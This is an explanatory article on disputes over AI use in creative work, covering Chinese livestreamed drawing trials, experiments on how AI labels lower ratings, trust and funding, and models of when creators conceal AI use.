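The illustrator Shuixing took part in a live drawing trial on 29 October 2025, after Xiaohongshu flagged a commissioned work as possibly containing AI. Qian writes that Shuixing finished a full illustration on the stream, that the accuser remained unconvinced but gave no further evidence, and that the bet ended unresolved. According to 凤凰网, most onlookers believed Shuixing and the intermediary quit after online abuse, but a well-known artist called Lao Lei then established that Shuixing had copied an AI image by hand. In both accounts, Shuixing could draw, and the livestream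 alone didn't end the argument.

A hypothetical example shows how much a verdict depends on who gets accused. Suppose 100 artists face trial. Some used AI because they can't draw well enough, some are skilled but used it anyway, and some are skilled and didn't use it. Suppose 90% of the first group lose. The two skilled groups lose equally often, say 20% of the time, because the trial measures only skill and nerves.

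| Unskilled AI users / skilled AI users / innocent | Artists who lose | Innocent among the losers | Artists who win | AI users among the winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 62 | 4 (6%) | 38 | 22 (58%) |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 34 | 12 (35%) | 66 | 18 (27%) |

In the first row, losing is good evidence of AI use, but winning clears almost nobody. In the second, about a third of the losers are innocent. Which row is closer to reality is unknown. One accuser estimated that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves, and an intermediary thought this was because people rarely challenge artists whose work has no visible problems. 凤凰网 counted more than forty trials in three months, with more than ten AI users caught each month, so artists seem to lose most trials. Those figures would fit the first row, but they would also fit a community whose voters usually side with the accuser.

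Artists quoted in TMTPost's *疯魔化的AI对赌事件* (2026), an essay critical of the trials, say that people once questioned only commercial commissions but now also examine pictures that hobbyists post for pleasure. If accusers are becoming less selective, a larger share of the accused will be innocent.

An accused artist could also cheat by hiring a better one to draw in her place, which participants considered hard to detect. One accuser discovered that the person negotiating with her was a spokesperson for another artist, who lived near an art academy. A camera pointed at the tablet can also miss a reference image lying beside it.

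### What the trial costs

Many people treat an accused artist's refusal to take part in a live drawing trial as an admission of guilt. One accuser objected that refusal "cannot be decisive evidence", since plenty of artists are socially anxious. Withdrawing after agreeing to a trial also looks like a confession, and accused artists withdrew more often than anyone else. Accusers feel some of the same pressure to take part. One told Shen and colleagues that a person who alleges AI use and won't bet on it is defaming the artist.

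Artists who accept a trial must draw under conditions that few of them normally work in. One trial limited bathroom breaks to five minutes and allowed only snacks on the desk. Artists avoid ordinary corrections because redrawing a line might look suspicious. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day at work, and early mockery in the chat broke her concentration. She had refused to show her hands and surroundings, a demand she found degrading, and she lost. These conditions put artists at a disadvantage if they normally work slowly over several days, with breaks and reference pictures.

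The TMTPost essay describes a trial that the artist won. An illustrator it calls Xiaolin had 4,100 yuan at stake after someone posted ten pages of supposed evidence against him. He redrew the disputed picture for six hours in front of about 10,000 people. Whenever he paused, viewers took it as a sign that he was waiting for a model to finish generating. The vote was 59 to 21 in his favor. The essay gives few details that readers could check, but it is useful alongside interviews in which no artist won.

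Winning a trial doesn't necessarily repair the damage. Laura Liu, an artist who has followed many of these disputes and wrote about them in a student newspaper at the London School of Economics, says that some illustrators stopped posting their work online even after proving their innocence, because of the bullying. Shen and colleagues found few ways to restore the reputation of someone falsely accused. The stake is supposed to compensate the winner, but a few hundred or a few thousand yuan won't replace lost clients, and some losing parties refuse to pay.

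Harassment can continue after a trial is held or cancelled. One accused artist whose trial was cancelled reported her harassers to the police, who opened an administrative case for insult. She said that people announce who won but rarely mention the psychological problems. Another participant worried about how many members of the community are minors. The intermediary Ziran told TMTPost that the trials have increasingly become public hunts, in which the crowd turns on whoever loses, whether artist or accuser.

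The intermediary has no formal qualification or legal backing, and can also be dishonest. In one case she disappeared with the money. Participants also described intermediaries who took bribes, received a percentage of the stake or secretly collected evidence for the accuser. The rules can also disadvantage artists who don't know the community well. One thought she would win by finishing a drawing live, and learned only after losing that the voters had judged something else. Others saw the rules change the day before the stream, during it, or after the result.

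### Why participants still defend it

Most of the people Shen and colleagues interviewed thought the trials were worthwhile, including some who had described the trials' failures in detail. Few claimed that a livestream could settle a case for good. One intermediary called it "a filter", and an accuser said it was a way of setting rules. Another participant argued that public scrutiny makes it riskier to use AI secretly and "does more good than harm." On this view, a few wrong or inconclusive verdicts are tolerable if the prospect of a trial deters many other artists from hiding their use of AI.

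They also saw no better option. Platform reviewers typically look at a finished image and a few process pictures, and participants had found suspicious works in featured rankings and among certified artists. An intermediary said trust between artists and clients had "simply snapped" because no official tool can determine whether a picture involved AI. A client who thinks she has paid for an AI-generated picture may therefore have to choose between accepting the loss and making a public accusation. Liu adds that the stake also protects artists, because people who have to put up money will hesitate before writing "Is this A.I?" under a picture.

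Liu's point is plausible and is the strongest argument for having a stake. An accuser who loses a challenge loses money and may face some public abuse, while an anonymous commenter risks nothing. But the protection is uneven, because both sides risk the same sum though usually only the artist's livelihood is at stake. It also does little for an artist whose accusers keep posting without ever proposing a bet.

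Nobody has measured whether the trials deter AI use. If they do, the effect should be strongest on people who couldn't pass one. A skilled artist who uses AI for occasional commissions has much less to fear, and clients may find her harder to catch by other means. Artists who lose a trial face public warnings, blacklisting, lost commissions and sometimes the removal of their platform certification. These punishments are easy to escape, though. An accused artist pointed out that someone who can open one new account "can open five", and some artists have kept selling to clients who never heard about the trial.

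To improve the procedure, participants suggested that Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace with its own escrow service, could hold the stakes, that software could replace the intermediary, and that a dedicated platform could supply certified voters. One proposed watching artists draw in person, which would make stand-ins and hidden reference pictures harder to use. These changes could prevent theft and some cheating, but an artist could pass a perfectly supervised test and still have generated the disputed picture.

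## How audiences judge work that is labelled as made with AI

The *disclosure penalty* is the fall in ratings, trust or price when people learn that someone used AI in a work that is otherwise unchanged. In the Chinese commission communities, for example, a client may be happy with a picture until strangers tell her that a model made it, and then value it less. Researchers have reproduced this effect with stories, poems and paintings. They mostly agree that it happens, but agree less about how large it is and whether it affects what people buy.

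### How an attribution experiment works

An *attribution experiment* tests whether readers think less of a story when they believe a model wrote it. Everyone reads the same story, but a computer randomly assigns each reader to see it credited to a person or to a model. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the credit must be the cause. Comparing ratings of AI stories with ratings of human ones would not isolate this effect, because the stories also differ in plot, style and quality. The credit is false for some readers, so researchers have to deceive them and explain afterwards.

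Manav Raj, who worked on the largest series of these experiments, told PsyPost in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the design does not measure how well models write. Everyone in his experiments judged the same texts, so the results do not show whether AI stories are usually better or worse than human ones.

Researchers measure how people rate the work, how much they trust the person who made it, and how much they are willing to pay. A label can change one of these without changing the others. A reader may enjoy a novel as much as before but think less of the novelist, and a buyer may say that a print looks cheaper but still pay the asking price. Evidence about one measure is therefore only weak evidence about the others.

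### Stories and poems

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). In most of them, each participant read one short text written by ChatGPT, credited either to an AI model or to a person, and rated its creativity, quality, enjoyment or general appeal. Crediting AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news item from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross.

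The team tried many ways of changing the size of the penalty, but none had a consistent effect. They compared poems with prose and first-person stories with third-person ones. They asked some participants to judge a text as art and others to judge its coherence. They had some participants read an article about the impressive emotional abilities of AI before the story. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but this did not replicate in the next experiment. In another, giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait made the penalty larger, but this did not replicate in two further attempts.

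Their earliest results were also misleading. In March 2023 the same three researchers reported in a preprint, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, that disclosing AI had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories and lowered ratings only for emotional first-person poems. Their later experiments, most with well over a thousand participants, found that disclosure lowered ratings of prose too. Raj withdrew the preprint in June 2024.

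Readers penalised stories credited to a person using AI about as much as stories credited to AI alone, in an experiment described in the study's online appendix. The 1,572 participants read stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022 and were presumably written without AI. Participants saw a story credited to a person, an AI model, or a person using an AI model. The AI credit lowered the appeal score by 0.393 points, and the shared credit lowered it by 0.390.

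The shared credit did not explain what the person had used the model for, so some participants may have assumed that the model did most of the work. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites research that links distrust of AI-labelled headlines to an assumption of full automation. The novelist who kept two smoothed sentences would be much better off if readers knew it was only two, but this experiment did not test a credit that precise.

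*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) used only truthful disclosures. One group wrote articles with different amounts of help from ChatGPT, and another group rated them. The researchers told some of the raters how each author had used AI. Those raters gave lower scores for quality, and their scores varied more. So even accurate and fairly detailed disclosure can lower an author's ratings, and it seems to divide readers.

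### An experiment that found no reliable penalty

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, ran a much smaller attribution experiment and did not find a reliable penalty for the AI label. They had Anthropic's Claude write two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, which was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or left uncredited. Participants rated the story from 1 to 7 and guessed how long the author had spent on it.

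| Credit shown | Average rating | Guessed writing time |
|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

*The rating averages four scores: creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend. The times are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very long guesses.*

The differences in ratings were small enough to be due to chance. Todasco and Cesare had predicted that the uncredited stories would score between the other two, but they scored lowest. If readers disliked AI authorship, a story credited to Claude should not have scored higher than the same story with no credit.

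The experiment was too small to show whether the AI credit lowered ratings, though. After exclusions it had 254 participants, of whom 77 saw the human credit and 83 the AI credit. Individual ratings typically varied by about 1.4 points either side of the average, so the true gap between the two credits could plausibly be anything from about 0.6 points in favour of J. Taylor to about 0.2 in favour of Claude. A penalty of 6.2%, the average that Raj and colleagues found, would be about 0.3 points here, well inside that range. Reliably detecting a penalty of that size would take roughly 370 people in each group.

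The two studies are therefore compatible. The smaller one makes a penalty of more than about 13% unlikely for stories like these, but it can't distinguish a 6% penalty from none. Todasco and Cesare say that they could detect only medium-sized effects, and that the true effect might be a small penalty, nothing or a slight benefit.

The researchers also found that 43 of the 300 people they recruited could not correctly say afterwards whom the story had been credited to, though the credit came immediately before a very short text. They excluded these people, as planned. Outside an experiment, such readers are still part of the audience, and a label they miss cannot change their opinion. An average penalty measured among people who remember the credit may therefore overstate the effect of a label on a copyright page.

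### Paintings and other images

The penalty for pictures labelled as AI-made predates the public image generators. In a study presented in 2020, researchers at the institute b<>com asked 565 members of the public to rate 40 impressionist paintings. b<>com's *There is a preference bias for human-made artwork* describes a mix of paintings by Claude Monet and Piet Mondrian and paintings by artists who work with AI. Half of the participants read that all the paintings were AI-generated, and half read that people had made them all. According to Dibia's summary, the AI label lowered ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. The disputes over consent and lost work had hardly begun in 2020, so they can't be the only reason for the penalty.

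In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each judged 28 images, half of them randomly labelled as AI-made. The label lowered the average score by 0.18 points, and it most affected how expensive an image seemed (0.45) and how much skill it seemed to need (0.30). *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* found a wider gap. Its 92 participants all saw the same artworks, and those who thought people had made them gave an average score of 5.12, compared with 4.47 from those who thought AI had.

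A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, gives a better idea of the usual size of the effect. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) found that an AI label slightly lowered how colourful or bright people thought an image was and how much they liked it or felt moved by it, and moderately lowered how meaningful they found it. One of the researchers, de Rooij, told PsyPost in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that people value labelled art less "not because it looks worse, but because it is interpreted differently." The finding about colour and brightness, which rests on only six studies, fits that explanation less well.

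Older participants showed a stronger bias than younger ones, which could mean that the bias will weaken over time or that people become more sceptical as they age. According to the meta-analysis, the results also varied so much between studies that the bias is probably not a fixed feature of how people respond to art. Raj and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent differences by age or any other characteristic of their readers, but most of their samples had an average age in the mid-thirties, so they had fewer older people to compare.

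### Trust in the person

Disclosing AI use can reduce clients' trust in a creator, and an illustrator may care more about being hired again than about the score for one picture. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied this loss of trust in 13 experiments. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports more than 5,000 participants, while Dibia reports more than 3,000. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that AI had helped with grading, and investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use. Softer statements, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, did not prevent the loss.

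These percentages are larger than the 6.2% for stories, but the studies used different questions and situations, so the comparison doesn't show that trust is more fragile than enjoyment. The results do suggest that a designer can lose a client's confidence over AI even if the client likes the design.

Schilke told Ober that trust dropped further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector, than when people disclosed it themselves. He called this "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned." The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers' own article, reports the same finding. Neither account gives the size of the extra loss, so it is unclear how likely discovery must be before silence becomes the worse choice. In the real cases described earlier, the audience often heard only an unproven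 claim of AI use. If people respond to a claim as they do to a discovery, a writer who never used AI could lose as much trust as one who did.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 261 people in Japan read texts of about 20 sentences and rated the author on qualities such as trustworthiness, competence and likability. The screen then highlighted some sentences as AI-generated or AI-edited, and the participants rated the same author again. This procedure resembles exposure more than the disclosure mentioned in the title. The highlighted share was chosen at random and ranged from none of the text to all of it, although a model had written everything. The more sentences the screen highlighted, the further the author's ratings fell on every measure.

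Participants formed an opinion of the author before they learned about the AI, much like readers who find out after finishing a book. Answering the same questions before and after being told may also have encouraged them to change their answers, since the reason for asking again was fairly obvious. But when participants were told that none of the text came from AI, some praised the author's sincerity and intelligence more than before. A disavowal can therefore raise an author's standing with people who had no suspicions, which gives both honest and dishonest authors a reason to make one.

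### Why a label changes people's judgement

One explanation is the *effort heuristic*, the habit of judging a work by how much labour it seems to have taken. The first step would be that people assume a human author put in more labour, and the guesses collected by Todasco and Cesare fit this very well. Participants thought the story had taken about 23 times as long when a person was credited. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, but this is weaker evidence, because someone who enjoys a story may then assume that the author worked hard on it. *Humans versus AI* describes an earlier experiment that gives more direct evidence. People judged machine-made art less harshly after they watched videos of robots physically producing it, even though the art was still made by a machine.

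However, ratings did not fall sharply when the apparent work was cut from two and a half hours to six minutes, which suggests that they don't depend mostly on effort. An exploratory analysis by Todasco and Cesare offers a possible reason. For one of the two stories, the AI credit seemed to lower enjoyment by about one point because readers assumed less effort, while something else about the credit raised it by about as much. Perhaps some readers were impressed that a machine could write the story. The analysis included fewer than 80 people, so this is only a guess.

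Raj and colleagues think that authenticity explains more of the penalty. They measured how authentic a text seemed in several experiments, and the AI label lowered that score each time. When they compared readers who gave the same authenticity score, the penalty disappeared. This would fit the idea that the label lowers ratings by making the text seem inauthentic. But participants gave both scores after seeing the label, and calling a text inauthentic may partly be another way of saying that they liked it less. To separate the two, researchers would have to change how authentic a text seems while keeping the label the same.

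*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) explains the effect of disclosure on trust in a person through *legitimacy*, the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper way. For example, if a personnel manager admits to using ChatGPT to choose which applicants to interview, her colleagues may feel that this is not how people normally hire, that she is avoiding the work, and that the choices are no longer really hers. The researchers describe these as concerns about typicality, commitment and authenticity. They found these concerns in written interviews, then ran an experiment in which disclosure lowered all three perceived qualities and, through them, trust. A second experiment confirmed the pattern.

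If people distrust AI use mainly because it is unusual, the penalty should fade as more people use AI and say so. But if they mind because they think a picture or a poem is supposed to come from someone's own mind, familiarity may not help much. The penalty that Raj and colleagues measured did not fade between March 2023 and June 2024, but that is a short period, and AI has become far more common since. Both research teams consider it an open question whether the penalty will last.

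#### Attitudes to AI

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from who took part. Todasco and Cesare found that participants who felt positive about AI were about as willing to recommend the story whether it was credited to AI or to a person, while those who felt negative preferred it when it was credited to a person. A sample with more enthusiasts would therefore show a smaller average penalty for AI credit, even if the critics felt just as strongly. In one of four experiments described in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, the bias against AI work appeared only among people who strongly believed that creativity belongs to humans.

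Being familiar with AI seems to matter less than approving of it. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often, and Raj and colleagues found no consistent effect of familiarity with AI tools. Nakano and colleagues found that people who rated their own AI skills highly were more forgiving, but they measured confidence in using and recognising AI, and people who feel confident with a tool may also like it.

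#### Kinds of writing

Nakano and colleagues used 18 texts, from an encyclopedia entry about an animal to a letter encouraging a friend in hospital. Trust and likability fell most for personal messages, such as thank-you letters. One participant wrote that using even a little AI in an apology letter made its sincerity doubtful. For passages of fiction and a prose poem, the author's apparent competence fell less than for factual description, but trust fell by a similar amount.

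Novels and poems are therefore not exempt, but readers seem to treat them differently from a letter addressed to them. Writing presented as the author's own experience might be an exception, because a memoir or confessional poem, like an apology, depends on readers believing that a particular person felt something. The withdrawn preprint suggested that first-person writing suffers more from an AI label, but Raj and colleagues did not find this consistently when they retested it, so it remains a reasonable guess.

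The participants' comments also show that a label can change what people notice. In 132 of the 929 comments, participants complained that the style was mechanical or unnatural. Most of these participants had just read the same sentences without knowing that any were AI-generated. In another 144 comments, participants doubted the author's expertise, and in 103 they complained about a lack of effort or personal voice. The most common response, in 183 comments, was that the author had used AI appropriately. Most of those comments were about texts with less than half of the sentences highlighted.

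### The author's gender, race and nationality

A label could harm some authors more than others. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) studied a related question, suspicion of AI use, in experiments that varied the author's apparent gender, race or nationality. Participants read a text, said how strongly they suspected AI and rated how likely they would be to hire the author. The author's apparent gender affected how strongly they suspected AI, and the effect depended on the style of the text. But strong suspicion roughly halved the hiring rating, to about 40 out of 100, for both men and women. Across all the experiments, people thought less of writing they suspected was AI-generated, whatever the author's apparent identity.

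This is evidence that the penalty is much the same for different authors, at least in hiring. It doesn't quite answer Jerry Falade's complaint that he faced extra scrutiny because he is Black. If editors examine some authors more closely, those authors will be penalised more often, even if the penalty is the same for everyone. The experiments also compared readers who suspected AI with readers who did not, and some may have suspected it because they already thought the writing was poor. A test that randomly gave the same novel an AI label and varied the author's race would be more informative for publishing.

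### Choices made without labels

People often prefer AI work when they aren't told who made it. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, showed 201 people human and AI images in styles such as cubism and impressionism. Participants rated how much they liked the images from 0 to 100, giving the AI images an average of 59.2 and the human ones 47.3. They could not tell the two apart and were slightly more likely to think that a person had made the AI images. Yet the more strongly participants believed that an image was AI-generated, the lower they tended to rate it, whether or not they were right.

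Participants in the study labelled the images themselves, so it was not an attribution experiment. Some may have disliked an image first and then decided that it must be AI. Grassini told Science Norway that he would not take the preference for AI images too seriously, because he and Koivisto chose the pictures and may have picked less appealing human works, some of which they cropped to a square.

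Other blind tests have had similar results. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, people shown pairs of artworks preferred those made by DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander ran a similar test with his readers. Even among the 1,278 who reported the lowest possible opinion of AI art, the two favourite pictures were AI-generated, according to Kill the DJ's *Even AI art skeptics prefer AI creations in blind tests*. Alexander did not think this made them hypocrites, because he had hand-picked varied and accomplished AI images, while his readers may object to the mass of similar ones they see online.

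Whether readers prefer human or AI literary prose depends on who the readers are and how the model was prepared. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers with or studying for a master's degree in creative writing imitated 50 famous authors in passages of up to 450 words, and AI models did the same. Readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. Some models worked from instructions and examples, while others were *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further on everything the author had published. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage.

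| Readers | Style, instructed model | Quality, instructed model | Style, fine-tuned model | Quality, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

*The percentages for instructed models follow from the published odds ratios.*

Chakrabarty and colleagues, using models from 2024, found that trained writers strongly preferred human passages to AI ones before the models were fine-tuned, but preferred the AI passages afterwards. General readers rated the AI passages slightly better for quality even before fine-tuning, but they barely agreed with one another, so their preference is an average of very different tastes. Writing 450 words in Margaret Atwood's voice is also a narrow test, because the human writers could not use their own voices and nobody had to sustain a plot. Newer models might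 do better. Many writers object to fine-tuning on an author's complete works, and readers' blind preferences do not answer that objection.

These results are compatible with the disclosure penalty, because blind tests compare two different works, while attribution experiments test how beliefs about a work's origin change people's judgment of it. A reader can prefer an AI passage to a human one and then mark it down when she learns where it came from, so her final choice depends on which effect is larger. As a rough illustration, taking 6.2% off the average score of the AI images in Grassini and Koivisto's study would leave them at about 55.5, still ahead of the human ones. If the two sets had started with equal scores, the same reduction would have put the human images ahead.

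### What people pay

Participants in these studies can give a low score without losing anything, so their answers may not predict what they would buy. In the experiments reported by PsyPost, people said they were less likely to buy a poster of a painting labelled as AI-made. Raj and colleagues ran a small test with real money, in which 864 participants could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text. The AI credit made no detectable difference to their choices. This is weak evidence that the penalty does not extend to spending, because the sum was tiny and this experiment did not find a clear overall fall in appeal either.

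The best evidence about real spending comes from Kickstarter, a website where people fund projects before they exist. Since August 2023 it has required creators to explain how their projects use AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) used keywords to identify projects involving AI from before and after the rule, then compared the change in their funding with the change for other projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average funding fell from $10,000 to $7,000 for AI projects and from $10,000 to $9,000 for the others. Wang and Liang would attribute $1,000 of the AI projects' loss to a general slump and the remaining $2,000 to the rule.

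Using the real data, Wang and Liang estimate that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. If both figures are right, the average amount given per backer also fell by about a fifth. Anything else that hurt AI projects from August 2023 onwards, such as any growth in public hostility to AI, would distort these estimates. The estimates also cover many types of project, so they are not specific to books or art.

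Still, the 39.8% loss is far larger than the 6.2% fall in ratings. One probable reason is that backers pay for something nobody has made yet, and must judge whether the creator can deliver it. In follow-up experiments by Wang and Liang, heavier use of AI made the creator seem less competent, and people were then less willing to pledge money. A Kickstarter backer is therefore more like the designer's client, who has to trust a person, than like a reader who already has the finished story. A novelist raising money for an unwritten book might lose more by mentioning AI than one whose book is already on sale.

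Buyers of finished video games seem more relaxed about AI labels. Steam, Valve's online game shop, has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024, and about a fifth of new games in 2025 carried a disclosure. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found that in a sample of games that disclosed AI, the typical game had 85.9% positive reviews, which is normal for independent games. But people who avoided a game because of its label don't review it, so a label could reduce sales considerably without affecting the share of positive reviews.

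Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, found that words associated with complaints about AI made up 22.3% of negative reviews for labelled games, against 17.2% for unlabelled games. The difference could be chance, since only 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews to include. The word list also contained "lazy" and "soulless", which players apply to bad games of every kind. Reviews of labelled games were clearly more negative in tone, but the label may not be the reason, because Wiesinger and colleagues did not account for the quality of the games.

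According to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), developers have complained that the AI label attracts bad reviews even when they used little AI. In January 2026 Valve narrowed its disclosure rule to generated content that ships with the game, excluding AI tools used only during development. The study also found that players check a developer's statement against what they see in the game, and sometimes against archived copies of the developer's web pages. They treat a mismatch as evidence that the developer meant to deceive them. Players can therefore still catch a developer who discloses only some AI use.

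## Why creators who use AI often do not say so

Valve requires game developers to tell players about their use of generative AI. Most authors don't have to tell their readers, and most of those who use AI don't. In April 2025 BookBub, a company that promotes ebooks, surveyed 1,229 authors, most of them self-published. About 45% were using generative AI to help with their work, and 74% of those users did not tell their readers. So about a third of all respondents used AI without telling readers.

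Much of this silence isn't deception. Among those who used AI, 81% used it for research, and many used it for marketing material and outlining. One author didn't mention using AI because it helped only with social media posts, research and schedules. Another called it "no one's business". A novelist who asks a chatbot how canal locks work and never mentions it is hardly hiding anything. *Concealment* is the narrower case of a creator keeping quiet about a use of AI that they expect their audience to mind.

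### When concealment pays

Disclosure brings a loss that is certain, while concealment risks a larger one. Call the cost of disclosure D, the loss from exposure E and the chance of exposure q. On average, concealment is cheaper if

q × E < D, which means q < D ÷ E

If a creator would lose 20 units by disclosing AI use and 60 by being caught hiding it, hiding it leads to a smaller expected loss unless the chance of being caught is above one in three. These numbers are invented, and different ones could change that threshold a lot.

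| Cost of disclosure (D) | Loss from exposure (E) | Concealment pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 33% |
| 20 | 120 | 17% |
| 40 | 60 | 67% |
| 60 | 60 | 100% |

Concealment becomes less attractive as the penalty for getting caught rises, and more attractive as the penalty for admitting AI use rises. A community that reacts with equal anger to admission and exposure is in the bottom row, where creators never do better by being honest. A rule that disqualifies anyone who admits to using an LLM pushes a nominee toward that row, though exposure would also damage her reputation. Nobody has measured D and E for the same creators, but Schilke's findings on trust suggest that E is larger.

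The chance of exposure also grows with time. If a novelist has a 5% chance of being exposed each year, her chance over ten years is about 40%, so even if hiding her AI use is worth the risk for one season, it may not be over a whole career. Her book stays in print while detectors change, and anyone can test it again.

Light users of AI have especially little reason to disclose it. If readers treat a person using AI much like AI alone, as they did in the experiment by Raj and colleagues, a novelist who discloses that AI smoothed two sentences may face nearly the full penalty for using AI, even though hardly anyone would have noticed those sentences.

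A creator who never used AI can still be harmed by a false accusation. Suppose she has a 5% chance of a damaging one and would lose 60 units, an average loss of 3. (She would lose less if her publisher stood by her, as H.M. Wolfe's did over *Daggermouth*.) A colleague who conceals AI use, has a 20% chance of exposure, and would also lose 60 if exposed loses 12 on average. Only the difference of 9 discourages secret AI use. If careless accusations raise the innocent writer's risk to 15%, the difference shrinks to 3, and avoiding AI protects her very little.

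### A platform that can require disclosure

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) adds a platform such as YouTube to this calculation. In its three-step model, the platform takes a share of what creators earn and runs an imperfect AI detector.

1. The platform decides whether creators must label AI work. If so, it sets a penalty for those it catches hiding it. If not, it still labels whatever its detector flags, but punishes nobody.
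2. Each creator works by hand, uses AI and labels it, or uses AI and hides it. Creators know how strongly their own viewers dislike AI.
3. Viewers see the work and any label, and value labelled work less. They can't recognise AI without a label. If the platform exposes a hidden use, they value the work less still, because they also distrust the creator.

Work done by hand is worth 1 to viewers and costs the creator c. AI work is worth v and costs only a fraction δ of c. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue. When viewers see an AI label, they value the work at a fraction f of its worth, and f varies from creator to creator. The detector is right with probability β, k is the extra reduction for hiding, and p is the penalty. A creator's profit is then

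- by hand: (1 − r) − c
- AI, labelled: (1 − r) × f × v − δc
- AI, hidden: (1 − r) × [β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Wu and colleagues draw their charts with r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. Suppose also that AI work is as good as handmade work (v = 1), AI halves the cost (δ = 0.5), and there is no penalty yet.

| Value that viewers still see in labelled AI work (f) | By hand | AI, hidden | AI, labelled | Best choice |
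|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.04 | By hand |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | Hide |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.38 | Label |

Creators whose viewers tolerate AI label their work as made with AI because the label does them little harm. Creators whose viewers strongly dislike AI avoid using it, since a detector would probably catch them. The creators who use AI and hide it are those whose viewers moderately dislike it.

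With these numbers, the platform does best by setting a penalty of about 0.11. The creator in the middle row would then make only 0.19 by hiding her use of AI, so she works by hand. Compared with having no disclosure rule, the platform's revenue rises by about 5%, because viewers get more of the handmade work they prefer. Creators' revenue also rises, but their costs rise by twice as much and the platform doesn't pay for the extra labour, so their total profit falls by about 11%.

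Wu and colleagues prove that the labelling rule lowers total creator profit in every case they consider. Without the rule, a creator who used AI had some chance of going unnoticed. Under the rule, creators who label their work give up that chance, and those who hide their AI use face a penalty and a loss of trust. Working by hand earns the same as before, so no creator can gain.

The platform benefits from requiring AI labels only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. When AI work is much better than handmade work, labels reduce the value of the platform's best material. When AI saves little money, the rule mainly discourages people who had little reason to use AI. As AI improves, the best penalty for hiding its use rises at first, because hiding becomes more tempting and the platform wants to stop all of it. The penalty then stays level while some creators begin to hide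 their AI use. Finally the platform drops the penalty, and nobody works by hand any more.

The conclusion about creators depends partly on the doubtful assumption that the value of handmade work stays at 1 however much hidden AI is in circulation. If viewers began to distrust everything without a label, as Bartz fears readers will, honest creators would lose money without a disclosure rule and might gain from one.

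Wu and colleagues' other assumption is that creators falsely accused of using AI all clear themselves on appeal at no cost. The detector is equally accurate on human and AI work, so at β = 0.6 it wrongly flags 40% of handmade pieces. If an appeal cost just 0.1, the average payoff from working by hand would be 0.16, and the creator in the middle row would go back to hiding AI despite the penalty. A rule enforced by a poor detector can therefore encourage creators to hide their AI use.

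### AI books on Amazon

Amazon requires self-publishing authors to report AI-generated text, images and translations, but not AI assistance. It doesn't show these disclosures to buyers, according to Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. An author can therefore follow the rule without readers learning that the book contains AI-generated material.

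To study how such books sell, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, took a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full texts through Pangram and matched the novels to daily sales figures from a major publisher. The table covers sales up to 90 days after release.

| Text flagged by the detector | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% of sellers |
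|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | about 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The average book with more than 25% flagged text sold about half as many copies as the average book with none. But such books' share of the sample's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. They also made up 31% of new entrants to the top 25 in each genre, which Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked using their own sample. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

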